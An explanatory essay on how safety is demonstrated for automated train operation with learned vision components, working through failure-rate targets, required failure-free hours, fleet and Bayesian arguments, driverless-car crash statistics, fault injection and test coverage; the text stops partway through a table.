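# Why statistics, experiments, expert judgement and simulation give weak evidence that distributed, continually learning control systems are safe

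## What are these systems, and what does it mean to prove one safe?

A shunting locomotive moves freight wagons around a yard and sorts them into trains. Normally a driver watches the track, obeys the signals and brakes. Automatic train operation (ATO) gives some or all of this work to a machine, which may assist a driver or run the locomotive with nobody on board. Before a railway uses such a machine near track workers and standing wagons, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers have established methods for this, but these were developed on simpler equipment. Some safety specialists now doubt how much those methods can show about a machine that learns from data and has parts in several places.

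Locomotives of this kind are already in use. *Railway unmanned technologies*, by the trade journalists Deinega and Savenkova (2023), reports that Russian Railways began automating Luzhskaya, a marshalling yard in the Leningrad Region, in 2015 and converted three diesel shunters there in 2017. The locomotives shunt by themselves, and a driver steps in only when something goes wrong. An onboard unit recognises objects up to 200 metres ahead and determines whether the locomotive continues or brakes. At another Russian yard, Chelyabinsk-Glavny, 19 of 24 newly developed systems were undergoing checks in controlled operation in spring 2026, according to www1.ru's *RZD launches the railway of the future* (2026).

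Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) describe a fuller design in *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems*. Two of them work at NIIAS, a Russian Railways research institute that helped build the Luzhskaya system, and the third works at TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company. The locomotive carries cameras and a computer to detect obstacles, a signalling system that keeps the train from passing a stop signal, and a separate protection device that monitors the rest. Fixed cameras beside the track cover places with poor visibility and send what they detect to the locomotive. An operator in a control centre watches several locomotives at once. The onboard computer errs on the side of stopping, but the operator can overrule false alarms by radio so that, for example, a plastic bag on the track does not halt the train.

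The remote operator has less information than a driver in the cab. *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (2026), from the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, concludes from trials that the display has to make up for the lost feel of driving, for instance by showing the speed in tenths of a kilometre per hour.

Together these parts form a control system, which is equipment that reads sensors and operates a machine by sending commands to its motors and brakes. The system is distributed, meaning that the parts that jointly determine whether the locomotive moves are in different places and depend on communication links. If one part fails, the others can compensate to some extent. But a single cause can also disable several supposedly independent parts at once, as when heavy snow blocks the view of both the onboard and trackside cameras. Engineers call this a common-cause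 failure.

### What learns, and when

The part that recognises obstacles is a neural network, a long formula whose numerical settings (its parameters) come from examples instead of from a programmer. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, write a very simple one as

F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here x is the input (such as the brightness of every pixel in an image), φ is a fixed curve, and the v, w and b are the parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs match a set of labelled examples as closely as possible, much as a statistician fits a line to points. Networks for vision stack many such layers.

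Nobody writes down what the network should do when a person is half hidden behind a buffer stop. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes the training data as an incomplete specification of a learned component, since no data set can contain every combination of inputs.

A frozen model is a learned component whose parameters no longer change once it is in service. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calls such a model "static". The same input always produces the same output, but that output can still be wrong. A tester who has seen the model handle one image correctly cannot assume from that alone that it will handle a slightly different one.

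Under periodic retraining, the developer collects new images from the yard, trains a new version, checks it and releases it. The model does not change between releases. The National Academies consider this kind of "outer loop" necessary for any system that will encounter things missing from its training data, such as a new type of vehicle.

Learning in service means that a component's parameters change from data gathered after deployment, without a new release for each change. A locomotive may then behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, although nobody has installed anything. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls such behaviour "non-stationary by design". *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a start-up's proposal for authorising robots, distinguishes all these cases and also separates learning at one site from learning across a fleet.

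Most systems in the field use frozen models, with or without periodic retraining. The 2024 concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, likewise applies only to models "frozen" at the time of approval. An argument that evidence becomes outdated because the system keeps learning may therefore be sound but not apply to most systems now in use.

### How safe is safe enough?

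The dangerous failure rate, λ, is the expected number of failures per hour that could lead to harm. Overlooking a person on the track counts as such a failure, but a camera fault that brings the locomotive to an unnecessary halt normally does not.

Safety standards sort the required rates into four safety integrity levels (SIL). *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the train maker Alstom, gives each level's range of rates for railway functions. The right-hand column converts these rates into the average time between dangerous failures for one system running continuously.

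| Level | λ per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

The Alstom engineers equate SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which fits only the strict end of the band. The figures apply to one function of one system, so a fleet would have failures more often. A thousand locomotives running round the clock at SIL 2 would together have a dangerous failure about every six weeks at the lax end of that level's band, and about every fourteen months at the strict end.

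The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends largely on the harm a failure could do. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give an example from older work on the Copenhagen Metro, where the function that prevents conflicting train movements is SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3. For automatic train operation, Shubinsky and colleagues put the typical requirement at SIL 2. The low speed of shunting helps keep the requirement down, though they expect future requirements to be closer to SIL 3. Using a neural network in the controller does not change the required level because, as Braband and Schäbe point out, the analyst treats the control system as a black box and looks only at the consequences of a wrong output. It may, however, change how one shows that the system meets that level.

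Traditionally, λ measures the rate of random hardware failures. Engineers treat a mistake in ordinary software as a systematic fault, which is present from the first day and appears whenever the triggering input arrives. The standards deal with such faults through rules for design and checking, which are supposed to make them rare enough to neglect. A trained network fits neither category well, because some share of its decisions will be wrong however carefully its developers followed the rules. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose reserving part of the permitted λ for the network's own errors.

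That share may be hard to keep small. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give 80 to 99 per cent as the typical target accuracy for AI models. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, does not convert directly into λ, the number of dangerous failures per hour, but a rough calculation shows how far such a model is from SIL 2. A network that judged ten images a second and got 99 per cent of them right would make 360 errors an hour. Most would do no harm, since the next image corrects many of them and false alarms only cause delays. Even so, the rest of the system would have to make all but about one in 360 million of those errors harmless to reach the upper limit of SIL 2.

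The Alstom engineers say that railways therefore use AI only where safety does not depend on it. Luzhskaya looks like an exception, or at least a borderline case, because a learned vision system there helps decide whether to brake, though a driver remains available.

### The safety case and its evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the shunting locomotive, the top claim might be that it stops short of any person on the yard's tracks at speeds up to 25 km/h, by day and by night, with a λ below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, each of which needs its own evidence. The cameras must recognise a person from further away than the braking distance, even in rain and fog, which shorten their view. The brakes must respond in time, and the locomotive must stop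 if its radio link fails.

The stated environment matters as much as the number. A system's operating conditions are the places, weather, traffic and tasks it is meant for, and how often each occurs. A yard with two weeks of snow a year and a yard with four months of it have the same kinds of weather but different operating conditions, so evidence from the first may be of little use for judging whether a system is safe in the second.

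Shubinsky and colleagues name six methods of supplying the evidence:

- Statistical evidence is the record of failures over time, including the number of failure-free hours: operating or test time in which no dangerous failure was observed.
- Experimental evidence comes from trials of the real system on a test bench or in the yard, for instance with a dummy on the track.
- Expert evidence is the judgement of specialists who examine the design and its documents.
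- Simulation evidence comes from running a computer model of the locomotive and its surroundings many times with varying inputs.
- Analytical evidence is calculation. Engineers describe the possible states of the system in equations and derive the failure rate of the whole from the rates of its parts.
- Process evidence concerns how the developer designed, built and checked the system, as opposed to how it behaves.

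The divisions between methods are partly a matter of convention. Rozenberg, Olshansky and Ozerov (2023), in *Big Data-Based Methods for Functional Safety Case Preparation*, also count six methods, but they separate laboratory tests from trials in actual operation and do not list process. They describe the safety case as the hardest part of the work at Luzhskaya and on the Moscow Central Circle, a passenger line, because the key component in both is a neural network for vision.

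### The claim that four of the six are "of limited use"

Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe (2024) conclude that statistical, experimental, expert and simulation methods are "of limited use" for proving ATO safe. They blame the distributed architecture, the changes that training makes to the algorithms, and the large number of vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a fault, disturbance or attacker put the system into a dangerous state.

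The claim is that these methods are limited, not worthless. The researchers regard statistics and experiments as the most objective evidence where they are feasible, but doubt that they are feasible because of the testing time SIL 2 would demand. They prefer to rely on process evidence and their own analytical method, so they have a stake in the comparison.

Behind the claim stands a list of seven features that, in their view, set ATO apart:

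1. The system consists of parts in different places.
2. It relies on machine vision, which bad weather impairs.
3. It constantly exchanges information with its surroundings over communication channels.
4. It has many vulnerabilities, and nobody can always say how many.
5. Its surroundings are likely to change, and its behaviour changes with them.
6. The parameters of its control algorithm change as the neural network trains on incoming and stored data.
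7. Its software has many branches, above all in the parts that detect and control rolling stock.

They add that the connections inside the system also change significantly, which further reduces the options for proof.

Some of the seven features are less new than others. Modern signalling equipment without any neural network also has scattered parts, radio links and branching software. The features also don't all apply to every part of an ATO system. *Innovative Methods of Ensuring the Functional Safety of Train Control Systems* (Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe, 2023), an earlier paper with nearly the same list, describes a generic core, with its databases and planner, as static and practically free from outside disturbance. It places the learning in the machine vision and in some of the displays.

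The sixth feature is ambiguous. Training on "incoming information flows and accumulated databases" could mean periodic retraining or learning in service. Elsewhere, the 2024 paper calls the vision system "constantly changing", which suggests learning in service, but it does not distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because the sixth feature does not apply to a frozen model between releases.

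Shubinsky and colleagues contrast all this with older railway practice, represented by a 2009 Russian Railways standard on safety cases for signalling equipment. Engineers applied it largely to devices and simple systems with a known and limited number of vulnerabilities. Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany* (2026) shows how simple such equipment can be. Until the end of 2025, operators at Mühldorf in Bavaria used an installation from 1899, whose levers and cranks moved switches and signals through wires. The mechanism prevented any combination that could send two trains onto the same path. Nearly a fifth of the German railway's installations for controlling switches and signals are still mechanical. An engineer can examine such a machine part by part, asking what happens if a wire snaps or a lever jams, and expect to finish the list of possible failures.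 Apart from wear, the machine also stays the same from year to year, so records from the past decade still apply to it.

Even if the 2024 claim is entirely right, it shows only that the evidence for the automated locomotive's safety is weak, not that the locomotive is dangerous. Suppose the locomotive has run for 1,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If its true λ were 10⁻⁴ per hour, a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 2, the chance of such a record would be about 90 per cent. If its true λ were 10⁻⁸ per hour, well within SIL 3, the chance would be almost 100 per cent, so the record does little to show which rate is the true one.

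## How many failure-free hours would a statistical demonstration need?

A short calculation gives the number of failure-free hours needed to distinguish a good locomotive from a bad one, if we assume that the dangerous failure rate λ is the same in every hour.

Divide T hours of running into many short slices of length d. In each slice the chance of a dangerous failure is λd, so the chance of getting through it without one is 1 − λd. If what happens in one slice has no bearing on the next, these chances multiply. There are T/d slices, so the chance of no failure in the whole period is

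(1 − λd)^(T/d) ≈ e^(−λT)

and the approximation gets better as the slices shrink.

Suppose a railway will accept the locomotive only if it completes T hours without a dangerous failure. A locomotive whose λ lies exactly at the permitted limit would pass this test with probability e^(−λT), and a worse one would pass less often. To keep that probability down to 5 per cent, the railway has to choose T so that e^(−λT) = 0.05. Statisticians then speak of 95 per cent confidence. For any confidence C the condition is e^(−λT) = 1 − C, which gives

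T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The numerator is 2.3 for 90 per cent confidence, 3.0 for 95 per cent and 4.6 for 99 per cent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the factors for 95 and 99 per cent. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote it to replace what they regard as thin guidance in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. The table below shows the totals the formula gives for the upper limit of each safety integrity level (SIL). The last column is for a single unit running day and night.

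| Level | Upper limit of λ per hour | Hours at 90% | Hours at 95% | Hours at 99% | Years for one unit at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 230 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,200 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 23 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 230,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |

Shubinsky and colleagues use a factor of 3, so demonstrating the upper limit of SIL 2 requires three million failure-free hours. They give the confidence as 90 per cent, but a factor of 3 corresponds to 95 per cent. At 90 per cent, 2.3 million hours would be enough. The error does not affect their conclusion, because 2.3 million hours is about 260 years, and no railway can run a prototype for that long either.

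Braband and Schäbe quote 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure matches the table, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times what the upper limit of the SIL 1 band requires. It fits only the band's lower limit, 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is also the upper limit of SIL 2. They remark that such totals are hard to accumulate in practice, which is true whichever SIL 1 figure is used.

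A good system can also fail the test. A locomotive with a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the SIL 2 limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million hours without a dangerous failure. At 10⁻⁷ the chance is 74 per cent. The railway can choose a test plan that tolerates some failures, but the test then takes longer. At 95 per cent confidence, it needs 4.7 million hours instead of 3.0 million if the plan tolerates one failure, and 6.3 million if it tolerates two.

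### Adding up the hours of a fleet

If the units are identical, their hours can be added together, so no single locomotive has to run for 342 years. A fleet of 500 locomotives, each working 5,000 hours a year, accumulates 2.5 million hours a year and reaches the total needed for the SIL 2 limit in about 1.2 years. SIL 3 would take 12 years and SIL 4 would take 120.

At SIL 2 this is a good reply to the claim that statistics can do little for automatic train operation (ATO), but it depends on having 500 locomotives. The three locomotives that Russian Railways converted at Luzhskaya would need 200 years at the same rate of use.

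The railway also can't get this evidence until it has put 500 unproven locomotives to work. If their λ were really 10⁻⁵, they would have about 25 dangerous failures in the first year. A driver in each cab could prevent most of the harm, but somebody would then have to record every time the driver stepped in because of a dangerous failure.

The hours count only if the system and its operating conditions stay the same throughout, and somebody notices every dangerous failure. Even a software update calls into question whether the system is still the same. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and brings logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than three times the total in the table. They still reject the argument, because the calculation is valid only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones, and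 they cannot see how anyone would demonstrate this for an operating system.

They insist on "identical", not merely "similar", and give an example to show why. A particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode, in which its normal function stops. The supplier's operating records do not contain that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even though its inputs match the supplier's records in every other respect.

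In another case, developers assured the assessors that their software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

For a locomotive that steers by camera, conditions can never be strictly identical, because no two days in a yard produce the same images. An assessor therefore has to argue that the differences do not matter, and the failure count provides no evidence for that.

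Noticing every failure is hard as well. If the locomotive fails to detect a track worker who steps aside in time, the log records no failure. A railway that noticed only one in ten such failures would need 30 million hours instead of 3 million to support the same claim.

The amount of testing also depends on how the railway states the target. The German research project safe.trAIn (2025), which studies driverless regional trains, judges obstacle detection by the probability of failure on demand, here the share of obstacles that the system misses. Regional trains rarely meet obstacles, and the project sets the target at 1 per cent, on the principle that the system should be as good as a driver overall. By the same arithmetic as before, 300 encounters without a miss give 95 per cent confidence that the system meets this target. A test team can manage that many, but the result holds only if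 the encounters are as varied as those in service.

In a shunting yard such a target would be too lenient, because people work on the tracks every day. Suppose a locomotive met a person on its track once every 100 hours and failed to detect 1 per cent of them. Unless some other device stopped the locomotive, it would fail dangerously once every 10,000 hours, a hundred times the SIL 2 limit. To meet the limit by detection alone, it could miss no more than one person in 10,000, and the demonstration would take 30,000 encounters.

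### Very low failure rates

The classic case against testing for very low failure rates comes from aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. They calculate that, at that limit, a tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

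Extrapolating from a program's improvement as developers fix its faults can still leave an impractically long wait. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a test program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed faults one by one. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was good enough, and they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) similarly regard how fast human takeovers of self-driving cars are falling as useful for planning but not as grounds for a safety decision.

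Running tests faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs slowly. If a program receives one input an hour and needs a tenth of a second to process it, a tester can run through a year's inputs in about 15 minutes. Even at that rate, reaching Butler and Finelli's target would take 32 years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and can run little faster than it does in service, and the same is true of a computer that analyses camera images. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

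This argument applies only partly to the locomotive. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ "moderate". SIL 2, the typical requirement for ATO, falls in the moderate range, but SIL 3 does not. Butler and Finelli also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system. A fleet of 500 locomotives could demonstrate the upper limit of SIL 3 in 12 years, if anyone can keep the system unchanged for that long. The same programme would be too short to demonstrate SIL 4.

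Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion, also in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can, by itself, give enough confidence in them.

A failure-free record supports confident predictions only over a much shorter period. Someone who starts out considering all values of the failure rate λ equally likely, and then observes T failure-free hours, should give the system only an even chance of surviving another T hours. They can give it a 95 per cent chance of surviving only about another T/19 hours.

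### What driverless cars have shown so far

Self-driving cars are the best real test of the fleet argument. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to miles instead of hours in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Smith (2018) quotes their main example in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

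Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the safety of self-driving cars before the cars reached the public. They estimated that demonstrating some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has covered almost exactly the distance in their example. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. At 25 miles an hour, this is about 11 million hours, more than three times the total for the SIL 2 limit. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

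| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is a small number, the long-run average for that distance could plausibly be anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so chance cannot explain the difference.

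The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of recording none.

A study from outside the company also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers.

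Driverless-car companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers compared only the 22 per cent of 736 driverless-car crashes that they judged serious enough. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

The data therefore support the claim that, on ordinary streets in these cities, Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers are. The claim does not cover motorways, which the comparison leaves out, or snow, which these cities rarely get. Waymo's crash rate is also an average over many software releases, because the company pools their miles to have enough data.

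Waymo states that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them. At the rate in the RAND example, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even no deaths would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence.

That would also show only that the cars are no worse than people. By a rough calculation, showing that they cause a fifth fewer deaths would take about five billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the lower rate, and a gap of 11 is about the smallest that would be unlikely to arise by chance. In January, Zipper (2026) took the sceptical side in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He was right about deaths and still is, but the evidence on injuries is now strong.

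Crash statistics also do not measure λ, the rate of dangerous failures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more someone ran into it from another direction. Most of these crashes were not failures of the driving system.

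Conversely, the system can fail dangerously without any crash. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got round it safely. After more than two minutes, a fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell onto the road below. If the fifth vehicle had also got round safely, there would have been no crash to count, although the failure would have been the same. Even this crash may not appear in Waymo's comparison, which leaves out motorways and any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo.

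### Starting from what is already known

The totals so far apply to an assessor who knows nothing about the system except its record. Assessors usually know more, for example that the system is a simple emergency braking device that engineers have checked thoroughly. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of λ, and updates it as failure-free hours accumulate. The updated distribution gives the probability that λ is below the limit.

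This differs from the 95 per cent confidence used above, which describes only how rarely a bad system would pass the test. The two are easy to confuse, and Ladkin and Littlewood themselves give 95 per cent confidence the Bayesian meaning, a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target.

Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible λ, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on those probabilities. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence justifies. Many priors are compatible with those beliefs, and CBI reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give.

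Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure, before the locomotive has run at all, that its λ is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it is below 10⁻⁶. Zhao and colleagues prove, for failures per mile, that the least favourable prior puts all the probability on two values. Carried over to hours, the 90 per cent goes to 10⁻⁷, the worst rate that the assessor's belief allows. The other 10 per cent goes to a rate just above 10⁻⁶, because a system that misses the target so narrowly is the hardest to expose. After T failure-free hours, the confidence is

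0.9 e^(−T/10⁷) / [0.9 e^(−T/10⁷) + 0.1 e^(−T/10⁶)]

At 830,000 hours this comes to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.044), or 95 per cent. The fleet of 500 would reach that level in four months instead of 1.2 years.

The reduction in hours depends entirely on the initial belief. An assessor who starts at 80 per cent needs 1.7 million hours, and one who starts at 50 per cent needs 3.3 million, slightly more than the formula without a prior requires. One who starts at 95 per cent needs no test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on verification of the simpler safety subsystems, on simulation, and on how many similar systems later turned out to be free of faults. If the initial 90 per cent is only a guess, the final 95 per cent is no better founded.

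A single failure can undo most of the benefit. Suppose the assessor also assumes that no real locomotive can have a λ below 10⁻¹², since mechanical parts sometimes break. After a failure, the least favourable prior puts the 90 per cent probability at λ = 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁷. Locomotives that good would almost never fail, so the failure would strongly suggest that this one is not among them. Getting back to 95 per cent would take about 14.6 million hours in total, with no further failure, or almost six years for the fleet.

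### When the failure log lacks detail

That calculation treats all failures alike. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that doing so can make even a deliberately cautious assessment too optimistic. They consider a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's next manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre (a false alarm) or allowing a dangerous one (a miss). A detailed log records the two separately, while a coarse log gives only the total number of failures.

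Their assessor starts out 90 per cent sure that the monitor errs no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and wants 95 per cent confidence in a somewhat weaker claim. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions with the more detailed log as with the less detailed one.

If a single error comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor with a detailed log needs roughly ten trillion more to regain the lost confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor with a coarse log. The ten trillion figure assumes there is evidence that even the best monitors occasionally make both kinds of error. Without such evidence, no number of further correct decisions would restore that confidence.

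The reason is similar to the one for the locomotive's single failure. If the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors never miss a danger, then on the most pessimistic reading one recorded miss proves that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who knows only that something went wrong cannot draw that conclusion, so the calculated confidence comes out higher. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to work out the worst case for every possible mix of false alarms and misses and use the lowest result. They had already described the caution of CBI as "relative, not absolute" in an earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). It holds only for the particular data, beliefs and statistical model used in the calculation.

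The numbers are illustrative and were not measured on a real car, and the case in which confidence never returns depends on an extreme belief. The lesson for record-keeping still applies to the yard. If the log records both needless stops and overlooked people as "vision error", nobody can calculate λ from it.

When the machine brakes and no accident follows, even a good log may not be enough to tell whether braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the machine had not braked.

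Salako and Muhammad (2026) also drop the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has even slight doubts about independence, confidence first rises with the number of correct decisions, then falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, a locomotive that has run only in mild winters could add thousands of failure-free hours without providing any more evidence that it is safe in snow.

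## What do experiments miss, and what does a count of the faults found tell us?

Because a test team chooses the conditions, it can test rare situations much sooner than they would arise in ordinary running. It can put a dummy on the track in fog, spray water on the cameras or unplug a sensor, and see within minutes what the locomotive does.

However, the results no longer give a failure rate directly. One failure refutes the claim that the system never fails in that way, but a success shows only that it did not fail in the case tried. Suppose the locomotive stops for a dummy in fog 30 times out of 30. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it would miss no more than about one person in ten in such fog. That is far from the one in 10,000 that the earlier shunting example required for SIL 2. To calculate λ, the team would also need to know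 the miss rate in every other condition and how often each condition occurs.

Shubinsky and colleagues therefore hold that experiments can only indirectly confirm or disprove that a system meets the required safety level, and that experimental evidence can supplement other evidence but is not enough on its own.

### Test settings and deliberate faults

Developers usually test the same system in several settings. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one specialist at each of nine companies that work on self-driving vehicles. Most described testing the software alone, then with the real computer, then with the complete vehicle, then on a closed track and finally on public roads. Tests of the software alone are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot expose hardware failures or delays.

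Even a frozen model may behave differently in different settings. One engineer reported that this can happen after developers convert and compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer. Another described serious, intermittent failures that nobody can reproduce under identical conditions. In such cases, a later test without a failure is weak evidence that a repair worked.

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see whether the system detects it and reaches a safe state. Engineers might disconnect a camera or corrupt a message between two computers. Shubinsky and colleagues have developed a version that introduces faults, disturbances and program errors into a system during partly realistic trials.

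Fault injection can save a great deal of testing. Suppose the locomotive's safety-related hardware develops a fault once every 10,000 hours, and the system detects 99 per cent of these faults and stops. Undetected faults then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is the SIL 2 limit. About 300 injected faults, all detected, would support the 99 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence, whereas demonstrating the 10⁻⁶ rate directly would take three million hours.

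The rate of 10⁻⁴ has to come from another source, though, and the injected faults have to resemble the ones that occur in practice. A team also can't inject faults it hasn't thought of. If a network fails to detect a track worker because of an unusual coat, every component is working as built and there may be no fault to inject.

The share of faults the system detects depends partly on built-in self-tests, which check the hardware while it runs. Shubinsky and colleagues point out that these tests were simple to build for older signalling equipment, which had fixed circuits and small microcontrollers. A modern high-performance processor is harder to check. The control program uses little of the processor's memory and few of its instructions, so the tests leave many of its elements unexercised. A fault in an element the program never needs does no harm, but the program may need some elements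 only rarely, and a fault in one of those could stay hidden until the element is needed. If the self-tests caught 90 per cent of faults instead of 99, the rate of undetected faults in the example would be ten times the SIL 2 limit.

The researchers propose extra checks. A separate safety device would have the processor run a sequence of instructions with known correct results, and the system would regularly compare what the onboard and trackside cameras detect.

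### A successful demonstration in September 2026

Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) reports that on 8 September Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented a train that can run without a driver from its depot to the platform where its service begins. The train prepares itself for the journey, tests its equipment, and detects and reacts to obstacles. Siemens' announcement, which has the same title, states that the tests demonstrated "technical feasibility". The head of its rail infrastructure business goes further, saying the project shows that fully automated driving is feasible "in open rail systems".

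The test conditions were narrower than that. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme, the train ran in a protected environment at no more than 40 km/h, with a safety driver on board. The track had the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed and its permission to proceed. Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* (2026) reports that less than 2 per cent of the German network had ETCS in 2025.

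One success is enough to show that something is feasible, but a safety claim covers all the journeys that will follow, including those on which a child climbs over the fence. The announcement does not give the number of runs the train made, the number of obstacles it missed or how often the safety driver stepped in. Even a thousand runs without a dangerous failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about three in a thousand runs fail dangerously under the same protected conditions.

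The partners followed only the first five phases of EN 50126, the European standard for managing railway safety over a system's life, with TÜV Süd as independent assessor. These phases run from the first concept to dividing the safety requirements among the system's parts. Formal validation and acceptance come later in the standard. The partners do not present the project as a finished safety case, and Siemens describes it as groundwork for later approval.

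On a second train, in the Stuttgart suburban network, obstacle detection ran in shadow mode, meaning that it processed real scenes during normal operation but did not control the train. Shadow mode exposes the system to many situations that nobody would think of staging, at little risk. However, it cannot show how the whole train would have behaved if the system had been driving, and somebody still has to establish what was really on the track.

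### Covering the combinations

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of inputs, situations or code paths that the tests have exercised. This share depends heavily on which set the team chooses.

Suppose a team describes a yard by 20 conditions, such as light, rain, speed and the clothing of the people in it, and allows five values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations. At one test a second, trying them all would take three million years. Teams therefore often aim for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from two different conditions occurs together in at least one test. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 conditions, each with 25 pairs of values, so there are only 4,750 pairs to cover. A single test includes 190 of them, and 50 well-chosen tests are enough to include them all.

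| What the tests should include | How many there are | Most that 50 tests can include |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 100 | all |
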